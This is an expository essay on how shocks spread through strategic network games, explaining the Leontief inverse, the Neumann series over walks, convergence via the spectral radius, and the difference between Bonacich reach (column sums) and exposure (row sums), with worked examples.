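# Bonacich centrality and the Leontief matrix as measures of how a shock spreads through a strategic network

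## What does it mean for a shock to spread among players who respond to one another?

A network game models several decision-makers who each care about what some of the others do. Economists use such games to study pupils who work harder when their friends do, firms that pool their research, and neighbours who each hope someone else will pay for something they can all enjoy. A change that begins with one player alters what others want to do, and their adjustments prompt further adjustments. The Leontief matrix and Bonacich centrality both measure the combined effect of these responses. The matrix lists the effect that a change at any one player has on every player. Bonacich centrality adds up those effects to give each player a single number, the total effect of a change that begins with that player.

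Both ideas began outside game theory. The economist Wassily Leontief worked out how much each industry must produce when industries use one another's products, and won the 1973 Nobel prize for this work. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich published his measure of a person's standing in a network in 1987. Golub (2018) notes in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* that Leontief had studied very similar quantities some thirty years earlier. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) proved in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* that in a common class of games, each player chooses effort in proportion to their Bonacich centrality.

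### Players, best responses and equilibrium

Two colleagues, Ruth and Karim, do research together. Each is a player, and each player's action is the number of hours they work per week. A player's payoff is the benefit of the work minus the strain of the hours. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2026) describes a game of this kind, in which strain grows faster than hours and the project gains value in proportion to the product of two people's efforts. An hour of Ruth's work is therefore worth more to her when Karim works more hours.

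Ruth's best response is the number of hours that gives her the highest payoff, given how many hours Karim works. Suppose it is 8 hours if Karim does nothing, and rises by half an hour for each hour he works. Karim's best response is also 8 hours if Ruth does nothing, but it rises by only 0.4 of an hour for each hour she works. If both start at 8 hours, Ruth's best response is 12 hours and Karim's is 11.2. Once they work those hours, their best responses rise to 13.6 and 12.8, and then to 14.4 and 13.44. The increases shrink, and the hours approach 15 for Ruth and 14 for Karim. Neither would change from those hours, because 15 is the best response to 14 and 14 is the best response to 15. A set of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others' is a Nash equilibrium.

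In the standard version of the game, all players know the whole set-up and choose at the same time, rather than adjusting in rounds. The equilibrium is a prediction of what they will choose, and the rounds only help to show why it is 15 and 14. But Golub shows that players who simply respond to what the others did last period end up at the same point, provided that the responses are weak enough for the steps to shrink.

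Ruth's and Karim's hours are strategic complements, since more work by one makes the other want to work more. Actions are strategic substitutes when more by one player makes another want to do less. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, state the difference in terms of payoffs. When others do more, a player's gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one rises under complements and falls under substitutes. They count smoking and the adoption of a technology among the complements. Their example of a substitute is a book that friends can easily lend, which a player has less reason to buy once a friend owns it. The friend's purchase makes that player better off, yet the player buys less, so the distinction concerns how people respond, not whether they help or harm one another. The relationship does not have to be mutual. Ballester and colleagues define complements and substitutes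 "from *i*'s perspective", which allows for a pair in which one player wants to do more when the other does more, while the other wants to do less when the first does more.

### Who responds to whom

The interaction matrix W has one row and one column for each player. Its entry in row i and column j, written w_ij, is how strongly player i responds to player j, so influence runs from j to i, against the order of the subscripts. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Networks, Shocks, and Systemic Risk*, use the same convention when they draw their networks, with an arrow from j to i wherever w_ij is above zero.

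One further number, the interaction strength α, multiplies the whole table. It lets an economist turn all the responses up or down together and leave their pattern alone. Each player's best response is then

x_i = α(w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_in x_n) + b_i,

where x_i is the action of player i and b_i is what that player would do if everyone else did nothing. With Ruth as player 1 and Karim as player 2, one can set α = 0.5, w_12 = 1 and w_21 = 0.8. Half of 1 gives Ruth's response of 0.5, half of 0.8 gives Karim's response of 0.4, and both have b = 8. The entries w_11 and w_22 are zero, since nobody responds to their own action.

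Lindquist, Sauermann and Zenou (2022), in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, built such a table for every team and working day at a mobile network operator's call centre, using the times at which 250 workers passed the turnstiles. They illustrate the method with three agents. The first works from 8:00 to 11:00, the second from 10:00 to 14:00 and the third from 13:00 to 16:00, so the second spends an hour with each of the others, who never overlap. Each agent's weights are shares of the time spent with teammates. The first and third therefore each put a weight of 1 on the second, while the second puts a weight of ½ on each of them. The weights are asymmetric even though the hours are shared, and most of what makes the measures interesting comes from such asymmetry.

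Across the whole sample, a 10% rise in co-workers' average current productivity raised a worker's own productivity by 5.3%, which corresponds to an α of roughly one half. Colleagues' output can also rise together because the day is busy or the manager is good. To separate out these common causes, Lindquist and colleagues used the fixed characteristics of people who worked with a worker's co-workers but not with the worker. They also found that a 10% rise in co-workers' *permanent* productivity, meaning how good they usually are, lowered a worker's output by 3.2%, probably because people free ride on strong colleagues. In the response rule, this second effect is part of b_i. Permanent ability cannot pass a shock along because nobody chooses it on the day.

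The same raw data can yield two different matrices W, depending on who responds to whom. *Production Networks* (Wolitzky 2022), a lecture on how trouble in one industry reaches others, starts from a table of how much each industry buys from each of the others. Suppose restaurants buy bread from bakeries. If the bakeries' ovens fail, the restaurants suffer, so the buyer responds to the supplier and the table itself serves as W. If people eat out less, the bakeries lose orders, so the supplier responds to the buyer and W is the table's transpose, with rows and columns swapped. Industries rank differently under the two shocks, because a supply failure does the most damage in an industry that sells to many others, while a fall in demand does the most damage in one that buys from many. Computing a ranking therefore requires first settling the direction of response, which a list of links does not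 provide.

### The response rule in matrix form

Writing out a line for every player soon becomes tedious, and matrix notation shortens all the lines to one:

x = αWx + b.

Here x is the column of all the actions and b is the column of all the standalone levels. Each entry of Wx comes from multiplying the entries in the corresponding row of W by the matching entries of x and adding the results. Ruth's row is (0, 1) and the actions are 15 and 14, so her entry of Wx is 0 × 15 + 1 × 14 = 14. Karim's is 0.8 × 15 + 0 × 14 = 12. Halving these gives 7 and 6, and adding 8 to each gives back 15 and 14. Multiplying two matrices means doing the same with each column of the second.

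The identity matrix, I, has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it changes nothing, like multiplying by 1 in ordinary arithmetic. A matrix times its inverse is I, just as 4 times ¼ is 1. To solve the response rule for x, we move αWx to the left-hand side, which gives (I − αW)x = b, and multiply both sides by the inverse of I − αW. The result is x = Lb, where L, the Leontief matrix, is that inverse. For the two colleagues, the matrices are as follows.

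| | W | αW | I − αW | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's row | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 1.25, 0.625 |
| Karim's row | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0 | −0.4, 1 | 0.5, 1.25 |

Multiplying I − αW by L gives I, so the two matrices undo each other. Ruth's row of I − αW times the first column of L is 1 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and times the second column it is 1 × 0.625 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 0, which gives the first row of I. Multiplying L by b, with 8 in both places, gives 15 and 14 again, without going through the rounds. Each entry of L is a total over all the routes by which one player can affect another.

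### A shock and its echoes

A shock is an outside change in b. Suppose the department relieves Karim of some teaching, and he now wants to work one hour more than before, whatever Ruth does. His b rises from 8 to 9. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) uses the example of a fall in a firm's production costs. In either case, the shock shifts a best response by one unit, but how far the action finally moves depends on the other players.

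Karim's extra hour is the direct effect of the shock. Ruth responds by working half an hour more, which leads Karim to add another 0.2 of an hour, which leads Ruth to add another 0.1, and so on in ever smaller amounts. These responses are the indirect effects, and some of them return to Karim, the player who received the shock. In the new equilibrium, Karim works 15.25 hours, an increase of 1.25 hours from a shock of only 1. Ruth works 15.625 hours, which is 0.625 more than before, although nothing outside the game changed for her. Together they work 1.875 hours more, of which 1 hour is the direct effect and 0.875 the indirect effects.

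In a larger network, the indirect effects also reach players who are not linked to the player first hit by the shock. Only neighbours directly affect a player's payoff, but those neighbours are affected by their own neighbours, and Jackson and Zenou point out that this creates chains of influence. Bramoullé and Kranton call two players interdependent when a small shock to one changes the equilibrium action of the other, whether or not they are linked.

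To say that a shock "spreads" is therefore to compare two equilibria, one without the shock and one with it. The model ignores the order of events. Often that does no harm, but it can mislead, as it does with the three call-centre agents. The first agent went home at 11:00, two hours before the third came in, yet in the model a good day for the third lifts the second and, through the second, the first.

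The measured size of a shock's effect on the whole network can depend on the choice of aggregate outcome, the single quantity used to represent all the players. The sum of all actions is the usual choice, and the figure of 1.875 hours is based on it. Acemoglu and colleagues name total payoff as a second natural candidate. In their basic game, total payoff equals half the sum of the squared actions, so an extra hour adds more to the total when it comes from somebody who already works long hours.

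Notation differs across this literature in two small ways. Bramoullé and Kranton put a minus sign in front of the interaction term, so with positive links, a positive parameter in their chapter means that players' actions are substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues multiply both the shock and the neighbours' actions by α, which scales every effect by α but does not change the ranking of players.

### Reach, exposure and removal

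"Who matters most in this network?" can mean at least three things, and Ruth and Karim are enough to pull them apart.

Asking how a shock spreads can mean asking which player's shock has the largest total effect. An extra hour for Karim adds 1.875 hours to the total. An extra hour for Ruth adds 1.75, of which 1.25 are her own and 0.5 are Karim's. Karim's shock has the larger effect because Ruth responds to him more strongly than he does to her. Bonacich centrality measures this total effect. Golub, who calls the same quantity a player's "keyness", warns that it is only one way of measuring which players are key, and that it guides an intervention only under assumptions about costs and benefits. If an hour's relief from teaching costs the department twice as much for Karim as for Ruth, the same money adds more hours when spent on Ruth.

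The spread of a shock can also mean how much each player moves when the same shock hits everyone, which is called exposure. If both colleagues get an extra hour, Ruth moves by 1.875 hours and Karim by 1.75, which reverses their earlier order. A player who responds strongly to others is easy to move but may not move others much. When the two players in every pair respond equally strongly to each other, each player's reach equals their exposure. Many textbook networks are symmetric in this way, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

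It can also mean asking whose removal changes the total most. If either Karim or Ruth leaves, the other goes back to 8 hours and the total falls from 29 to 8, so the two tie on this question. Ballester and colleagues explain that removing a player takes away both the player's own action and every chain of responses that ran through that player. They measure the combined loss with inter-centrality.

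*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measures part of the effect of removing a player from a network, using the sudden and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent scientists. The quality-adjusted publication output of their direct collaborators fell by 5 to 8% on average, and the decline lasted. The full effect would also include the papers that the dead scientists would have written and any losses among their collaborators' collaborators.

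## How does the inverse of I minus αW add up all the routes a shock can take?

Karim's extra hour came back to him as 0.2 of an hour, then as 0.04, and so on. The Leontief matrix gave the final figure of 1.25 hours in one step. Substituting the response rule into itself shows that the inverse is a sum over rounds, though its formula doesn't look like one.

The rule x = b + αWx has x on both sides. Replacing the x on the right with b + αWx gives

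x = b + αWb + α²W²x,

where W² is W times W. Replacing x again adds a term in W²b and leaves a remainder in W³x. After k replacements,

x = (I + αW + α²W² + … + αᵏWᵏ)b + αᵏ⁺¹Wᵏ⁺¹x.

If the remainder shrinks to nothing as k grows, x equals the endless sum times b. But x also equals Lb, whatever b is, so the two matrices must be the same:

L = I + αW + α²W² + α³W³ + …

This is the Neumann series, named after Carl Neumann, who used it in 1877. It is the matrix version of the geometric series formula 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a), which holds when a is between −1 and 1.

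For Ruth and Karim, αW has zeros on the diagonal, 0.5 in the other entry of Ruth's row and 0.4 in the other entry of Karim's. Its square has 0.2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The even powers therefore add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 in each diagonal entry. The odd powers add up to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 in Ruth's off-diagonal entry and 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 in Karim's. These sums are the four entries of L given earlier.

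### Each power of W adds up the walks of one length

By the rule for multiplying matrices, the entry of W² in row i and column r is

w_i1 w_1r + w_i2 w_2r + … + w_in w_nr.

Each product stands for a two-step route from r to i. In the first product, player 1 responds to r and player i responds to player 1. If either link is missing, the product is zero. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it, so the entry is the total weight of all two-step routes from r to i.

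Among the three call-centre agents, a change in the second agent's work can return to that agent by two routes, through the first agent or through the third. Each route has weight 1 × ½, and the middle entry of W² is their sum, 1.

The same reasoning works for routes of any length. Suppose the entries of Wᵏ are the total weights of all k-step routes. Multiplying by W adds a final step to each route and sums over every player from whom that step could start, giving the total weights of all routes with k + 1 steps. Since the claim is true of W, it is true of every power of W. The factor αᵏ discounts each k-step route by α once for every step.

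Authors differ on which direction these routes run. *Exact Inference on Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology using Path-Sums* (2014), a paper on statistical networks, draws the link for entry (i, j) from j to i, in the direction of influence. Golub draws it from i to j, from the player who responds to the player who prompts the response. The arithmetic is the same, but a reader who mixes the two conventions will attribute a shock to the wrong player.

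The routes are walks, which may pass through the same player more than once, because matrix multiplication includes every player as a possible next stop, even one already visited. The route from Karim to Ruth and back is a walk of length two, and it supplies the 0.2 in his total. Without such returns, his entry would be 1 instead of 1.25. Ballester and colleagues call these routes "paths", but their definition allows repeat visits because it only requires each player to have a link to the next. Giscard, Thwaite and Jaksch (2011), in *Evaluating Matrix Functions by Resummations on Graphs*, reserve "path" for a walk that visits nobody twice. A finite network has only finitely many paths in this narrower sense, but it has infinitely many walks if it contains a loop.

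Each term of the series is also one round of responses, which combines the effects of all walks of the same length. When a one-unit shock hits player r, only r moves at first, by one unit, as given by column r of I. The players who respond to r then move by the amounts in column r of αW. Those who respond to them add the amounts in column r of α²W², and so on.

In the rounds that Golub describes, players may start with any actions. After t rounds, the remaining effect of those actions is αᵗWᵗ times the vector of starting actions, which shrinks to zero under the same condition that makes the series converge.

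### A chain and a ring

In an example with three players and α = 0.5, player 2 responds to player 1 and player 3 responds to player 2, both with weight 1. Player 1 responds to nobody, so the network is a chain. If player 1 responds to player 3 with weight 1, the chain becomes a ring.

| | Player 1's row | Player 2's row | Player 3's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: W | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
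| Chain: W² | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chain: L | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Ring: W | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Ring: W² | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ring: L | 8/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 4/7, 8/7, 2/7 | 2/7, 4/7, 8/7 |

The chain has one walk of length two, from player 1 to player 3, and none of length three, so W³ and all higher powers are zero. L = I + 0.5W + 0.25W² is therefore exact. A unit shock to player 1 moves player 2 by 0.5 and player 3 by 0.25, but a shock to player 3 moves no other player.

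The chain also exposes a misprint in the chapter by Acemoglu and colleagues. Their equation (14) expands an entry of the Leontief matrix as

ℓ_ir = 1 + αw_ir + α²(w_i1 w_1r + … + w_in w_nr) + …

for every i and r. The leading 1 comes from the identity matrix, so it belongs only on the diagonal, where i and r are the same player. Read literally, the equation would make the first column of the chain 1, 1.5 and 1.25, and player 2 would move further than player 1, who took the shock. The chapter's results do not depend on the misprint, because they rest on the definition of L as an inverse. In its example of a star, where everyone responds only to the player at the centre, the chapter correctly gives a shock to an outer player a total effect of 1. With a 1 in every entry, that total would be n, the number of players.

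In the ring, a shock to player 1 reaches player 2 at half strength, player 3 at a quarter and player 1 again at an eighth. The returning eighth then sets off on the same trip. Player 1's total movement is

1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/(1 − 1/8) = 8/7.

Player 1's total move can also be found without an infinite sum. If player 1 moves by a in total, an eighth of a comes back round the loop, so a = 1 + a/8 and a = 8/7. Player 2 moves by half of that, 4/7, and player 3 by a quarter of it, 2/7.

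Closing the loop raises every entry in the first column by a seventh. The other two columns change more, because a shock to player 3 used to stop there and now reaches everyone.

Giscard and colleagues proved that this shortcut works in any finite network. The infinite sum over walks reduces to a finite sum over paths if we correct at each player for the loops that start and end there. The ring has a single path from player 1 to player 3, with weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying this by the correction at player 1, which is 8/7, gives 2/7. Players 2 and 3 need no correction because the method deletes each player from the network once the path has passed through, and deleting player 1 breaks the ring. Applying 8/7 at all three players would count the same trips round the ring three times.

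### The condition for a finite total

A loop allows infinitely many walks, so the total stays finite only if their weights shrink fast enough. Suppose three friends all respond to one another with weight 1. A walk can continue in two ways at every step, so 2ᵏ walks of length k start from each friend. Together they have weight (2α)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows only if α is below ½. The general limit uses eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of W is a number λ for which some column of numbers z, not all zero, satisfies Wz = λz. The spectral radius r(W) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. It is 2 for the three friends, 1 for the ring and 0 for the chain.

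If W has no negative entries, the Neumann series converges exactly when αr(W) is below 1. To show that convergence requires this, let z be an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ. If the series converges, its terms αᵏWᵏ shrink to zero, so αᵏWᵏz = (αλ)ᵏz does too. Therefore αλ has an absolute value below 1 for every eigenvalue λ.

For the other direction, suppose that αr(W) is below 1, and call it ρ. Suppose also, for now, that a walk leads from every player to every other. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Golub uses throughout his essay, then guarantees a column p with only positive entries for which Wp = r(W)p. It follows that αᵏWᵏp = ρᵏp. In row i, this equation adds up n products, one for each player j, and the total is ρᵏp_i. No product is negative, so none can exceed the total. Each entry of the kth term is therefore limited:

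(αᵏWᵏ)_ij ≤ ρᵏ p_i / p_j.

The right-hand side shrinks geometrically, so the series has a finite sum. To confirm that the sum is the inverse, multiply it out:

(I − αW)(I + αW + … + αᵏWᵏ) = I − αᵏ⁺¹Wᵏ⁺¹.

Everything in between cancels, and the last term vanishes as k grows.

If some players cannot reach one another, as in the chain, add the same tiny positive number to every entry of W. Everyone can then reach everyone, and the eigenvalues change so little that ρ stays below 1. The powers of the original matrix are no larger than those of the altered one, so they approach zero too, which completes the proof. L also has no negative entries, because it is a sum of terms that have none. So when all actions are complements, a positive shock lowers nobody's action.

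Some checks are quicker than computing eigenvalues. If each row of W sums to one, multiplying a column by W replaces its entries with weighted averages of them. This leaves a column of ones unchanged and cannot produce an entry larger than the column's largest, so the spectral radius is 1 and the condition is that α is below 1. More generally, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) show in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* that it is enough for each player's responses to all the others to add up to less than one. The series can still converge when they don't. If Ruth added two hours for each of Karim's and he added 0.4 of an hour for each of hers, a trip round their loop would have weight 0.8, and the series would converge to 5 on the diagonal.

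### What happens in the game when the condition fails

Naghizadeh and Liu give an example with two players who can each choose any effort of zero or more. Each would choose 1 if the other did nothing, and adds two units for each unit of the other's effort. If both start at zero and keep responding to the other's last effort, their efforts run 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Solving the two equations directly gives an effort of −1 for each player. The game does not allow negative effort, so it has no Nash equilibrium.

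The inverse still exists here. The matrix I − αW has ones on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, and its inverse has −1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere. The loop shortcut gives the same −1/3, from 1/(1 − 4). A computer will return these numbers without an error message, although they describe no response that the players could make. An economist who computes L should therefore check the spectral radius first.

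Naghizadeh and Liu prove that in a game of complements with no upper limit on effort, an equilibrium exists for *every* set of payoffs only if the spectral radius of the responses is below 1, and that the equilibrium is then unique. Particular payoffs can still allow an equilibrium when the condition fails. Suppose two players each add 2 units of effort for every unit the other exerts, and effort is so burdensome that each player's standalone level is −1. If neither can go below zero, both doing nothing is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing 1, since −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. The Leontief matrix does not determine which of the two will occur.

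In economic terms, the cost of effort has to rise fast enough to outweigh the pull of other people's effort. Ballester and colleagues stress that the condition limits how strong the pull is relative to this rise in cost, not how strong it is in absolute terms.

Two networks that each meet the condition can fail it when combined. In *United We Fall*, Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh (2024) study players who interact in two settings at once, such as firms that depend on one another in both communications and energy. Their example uses substitutes, but the same numbers work for complements. In the first setting, player 1 responds to player 2 with strength 4, and player 2 responds to player 1 with strength 0.2, so the loop has weight 0.8. In the second setting, player 2 responds to player 1 with strength 1, but player 1 does not respond to player 2, so there is no loop. If both settings count equally,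 the strengths average to 2 and 0.6, and the loop has weight 1.2. Averaging combines player 1's strong response in the first setting with player 2's stronger response in the second, which pushes the loop's weight above 1 and leaves a game of complements with positive standalone levels without an equilibrium.

The totals grow very large before the condition fails. In the ring, player 1's own entry is 1/(1 − α³), which is 1.14 when α is 0.5, 3.7 when α is 0.9 and 33.7 when α is 0.99. At 0.99 the other two players move almost as far as player 1, by 33.3 and 33.0, so the outcome is almost the same whichever player takes the shock. Near the limit, a small error in α also changes the totals a great deal. Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh prove that a unique equilibrium shifts only slightly if the payoffs or links change by a small enough amount, but close to the limit that amount is tiny.

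Actions can stay finite as α approaches 1. In a coordination game that Golub describes, each player wants to match a weighted average of other people's actions and an ideal of their own, with weight α on the others' actions and 1 − α on the ideal. The standalone part therefore shrinks as α rises, which keeps actions from exploding. At α = 1 the ideals drop out, and any action that everyone shares is an equilibrium.

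A ceiling on effort also keeps efforts from growing without limit. The two players' efforts that ran 1, 3, 7 and 15 would rise to the ceiling and stay there. *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks* (2019) establishes exactly when such capped games have a single equilibrium, for spectral radii of at most 1.

### How many rounds are enough

Rounding errors piled up when economists inverted a large table of industries by hand or on an early computer. Saibel and Berger (1957), in *Power Series Inversion of the Leontief Matrix*, credit F. V. Waugh with proposing the Neumann series instead, which economists could stop early, once it was as close to the inverse as they needed.

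The error is easy to bound when the rows of W sum to one. The rows of every power of W then also sum to one, because an average of averages is still an average. If one stops after the term αᵏWᵏ, each row of the missing part sums to

αᵏ⁺¹ + αᵏ⁺² + … = αᵏ⁺¹/(1 − α).

If the sum stops after the αᵏWᵏ term, no entry of L is off by more than αᵏ⁺¹/(1 − α). For a unit shock to everyone, this bound is exactly how far each player still has to move. Each player's full movement in that case is 1/(1 − α), so the missing share is αᵏ⁺¹.

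| α | Share missing after 3 rounds of responses | Rounds needed to come within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 458 |

The bound applies to one player's movement. The total error across all n players can be up to n times as large, so a ranking by total effect may need more rounds than the table suggests.

Computers now invert large matrices directly, but the table is still useful when the rounds take time. Suppose firms revise their plans once a quarter and α is 0.9. Nine months after a shock to all of them, the firms have responded to one another three times, and about two-thirds of the effect is still to come.

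## Why does a column sum measure a player's reach, and what does a row sum measure?

In the three-player chain with α = 0.5, the first column of L is 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Its sum, 1.75, is the total effect of a unit shock to player 1. This total is player 1's Bonacich centrality, or reach. In general, the sum of column i is player i's reach, v_i.

A row of L shows how one player responds to a shock at each player in the network. Row 3 of the chain's matrix is 0.25, 0.5, 1. Its sum, 1.75, is player 3's exposure, which is how much player 3 moves if all three players receive a unit shock at once.

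| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (column sum) | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Exposure (row sum) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Ranking the players by reach gives the reverse of ranking them by exposure. Player 1 responds to nobody, so shocks to other players don't affect it, while player 3 is affected by every shock and passes none on. Both lines of the table add up to 4.25 because each total includes every entry of L once. Average reach therefore equals average exposure in any network.

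### Reach depends on who responds

A player's reach can also be worked out from the reach of other players. Since L is the inverse of I − αW, we have L(I − αW) = I, and so L = I + αLW. For the entry in row m and column i, this means

ℓ_mi = I_mi + α(ℓ_m1 w_1i + ℓ_m2 w_2i + … + ℓ_mn w_ni),

where I_mi is 1 if m and i are the same player and 0 otherwise. Now add up the whole column, over every m. The first terms add up to 1, and the entries ℓ_mj add up to v_j for each player j. The result is

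v_i = 1 + α(v_1 w_1i + v_2 w_2i + … + v_n w_ni).

The 1 is the shock itself. Player j responds to it directly by αw_ji, and this response has the same effect as a shock of that size to player j, so each unit of it adds v_j to the total. In the chain, we can start from the end. Nobody responds to player 3, so v_3 = 1. Then v_2 = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and v_1 = 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Ruth and Karim respond to each other, so we have to solve their two equations together, which gives 1.75 for Ruth and 1.875 for Karim, as before.

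A player gains reach when central players respond to them. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret the equation as meaning that a player is more central if they interact strongly with central players, which is right only if "interact" means that the central players respond to that player, because responding to central players adds nothing to a player's reach.

Responding to others raises exposure instead. Multiplying in the other order gives L = I + αWL, and adding along row i gives player i's exposure, e_i:

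e_i = 1 + α(w_i1 e_1 + w_i2 e_2 + … + w_in e_n).

The formulas for a player's reach (the column sum) and exposure (the row sum) differ only in the order of the subscripts. Reversing the direction of every response in the network would therefore swap each player's reach and exposure.

### When the two sums agree

If W is symmetric, w_ij equals w_ji, so the two equations are the same. They have only one solution, so every player's reach equals their exposure. The two can also be equal when W is not symmetric. In the ring, each player responds to one neighbour and influences the other, but both sums are 2 for everyone.

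If each row of W sums to one, all players have the same exposure, the 1/(1 − α) found earlier, but their reach can still differ. For example, with α at 0.5, each of the three call-centre agents has an exposure of 2, but the agent who overlaps with both of the others has a reach of 2.67, while the other two have 1.67 each. Their reaches add up to 6 because total reach must equal total exposure. In a regular network, where the columns of W also sum to one, all players also have the same reach, 1/(1 − α).

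### The star

Acemoglu and colleagues use a star to show how unequal reach can become. All n players respond with weight 1 to player 1, the hub, and to nobody else. The hub also responds to its own action, which an industry does if it uses some of what it makes, as power stations use electricity. Nobody responds to the outer players, so each has a reach of 1. The hub's reach is

v_1 = 1 + α(v_1 + (n − 1)),

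which gives v_1 = 1 + αn/(1 − α). With ten players and α at 0.5, that is 11 against 1. A unit shock makes the hub move by 2, because half of each movement feeds back into the next, and each of the other nine players moves by half as much as the hub. Without the hub's response to itself, its reach would be only 5.5.

If the rows of W sum to one, no player in a ten-player network can have a column sum above 11 at this α. The ten column sums add up to 20 and each is at least 1, so the other nine players account for at least 9.

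Everyone in the star has an exposure of 2, including the hub. A model of opinions helps show how players can be equally exposed when their reach is so unequal. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people's final opinions mix their own initial opinions with the opinions of those who influence them. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, point out that the rows of the inverse determine people's final opinions, while the column sums measure power. Suppose the ten players in the star each give half the weight to their own initial opinion and half to the hub's current one. The weights on the initial opinions add up to one in every player's final opinion. But the hub's initial opinion makes up 55% of the average final opinion, and each other player's makes up 5%.

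A star network drawn without arrows can mislead because it doesn't show who responds to whom. If the hub responds to each of nine outer players with weight 1/9 and nobody responds to the hub, the hub has the highest exposure, 1.5, but the lowest reach, 1.

### From Leontief to Katz

Column sums of this kind first appeared in economics. *A Review of Input-Output Analysis* (Christ, 1955) describes an input-output table as having one row and one column for each sector of the economy. Economists use the table to calculate how much of each product every industry uses to make one unit of its own. An industry's output must cover what other industries use and what final buyers take, so output obeys the same kind of equation as the players' actions, with final demand in place of the standalone levels. Szyrmer and Walker describe the Leontief inverse as the transformation that turns final demand into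 output.

Suppose a pound's worth of bread takes 40 pence of flour, and a pound's worth of flour takes 50 pence of grain. One more pound of demand for bread requires a pound of bread, 40 pence of flour and 20 pence of grain. These are the entries in bread's column, and their sum, £1.60, is the total extra output across the economy. In 1956, the economist Rasmussen divided the column sums and the row sums by their averages to find the industries that matter most. He called the column index the "power of dispersion", which is close to reach, and the row index the "sensitivity of dispersion", which is close to exposure.

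The statistician Leo Katz arrived at the same sums while studying social status. Researchers who asked group members to name one another usually measured a person's status by how many people chose them. Katz (1953), in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, also took into account who those people were. His matrix has a 1 in row i and column j if person i chooses person j. He summed the columns of the matrix and of all its powers, discounting each step by a number he interpreted as the probability that a single link works. He left out the identity matrix at the start of the series, so his index is v_i − 1.

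His example has six people, and the question might be which of them really knows what is going on. A discount of ½ gives the following results.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people who choose them | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Katz's index, before rescaling | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

Four people choose F and only two choose A, but A ranks first because the two who choose A are D and F. E and B have one supporter each, but E scores much higher because its supporter is D. B's supporter is C, whom nobody but B chooses.

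Other researchers had part of the idea earlier, and others extended it. *Spectral Ranking* (2009), which sets out a general theory of such measures, credits Landau, Seeley and Berge with rankings based on eigenvectors, Katz with the discount, and the sociologist Charles Hubbell with allowing people some status from outside the network. Hubbell acknowledged the link to Leontief's method in the title of his 1965 paper, "An input-output approach to clique identification".

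### Bonacich's second parameter

Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, proposed a whole family of measures, with two parameters. He wrote β for the interaction strength and used α for a factor that only rescales the scores. If we keep α for the interaction strength, write s for the scaling factor and R for his matrix of relationships, his formula is

c = s(I − αR)⁻¹R**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. Each player's score is the sum, over everyone they have a link with, of s plus α times that person's score.

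Today's measure is a simple transformation of this one. If s is 1 and R is the transpose of W, then

v_i = 1 + αc_i.

The 1987 measure leaves out the shock itself and discounts every walk by one step too few. Multiplying by α corrects the discount, and adding 1 includes the shock. In the chain, this turns the 1987 scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 into 1.75, 1.5 and 1. Ballester and colleagues give the same relation for row sums. As long as α is positive, the two measures rank players identically.

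Bonacich's main innovation was to let the interaction strength be negative. He wanted to explain bargaining experiments that the sociologist Karen Cook and colleagues published in 1983. In one of them, five people were placed in a line, F–E–D–E–F. Neighbours could divide 24 points between them, but each person could make only one deal per round. D, in the middle, was the most central by every conventional measure, but the E positions made the most profit. An E took an average of 13.97 of the 24 points when dealing with D and 15.43 when dealing with an F.

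In Bonacich's explanation, a bargainer gains from having partners with few other options. Each F has only one good partner, which puts the E next to it in a strong position. D can deal only with the two Es, who each have an F to fall back on. A negative parameter captures this, because a player's score then falls when their partners' scores rise.

| Interaction strength | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
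| 0.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

(These scores use s = 1.) Only the negative value puts E ahead of D, as in the experiment.

When α is negative, the formula v_i = 1 + αc_i reverses the 1987 ranking. At α = −0.4, the column sums of L are 0.69 for D, 0.38 for E and 0.85 for F. E has the most bargaining power, but a shock to E has the smallest total effect because its neighbours' responses offset much of it. The 1987 score is therefore unsuitable for ranking shocks in a game of strategic substitutes.

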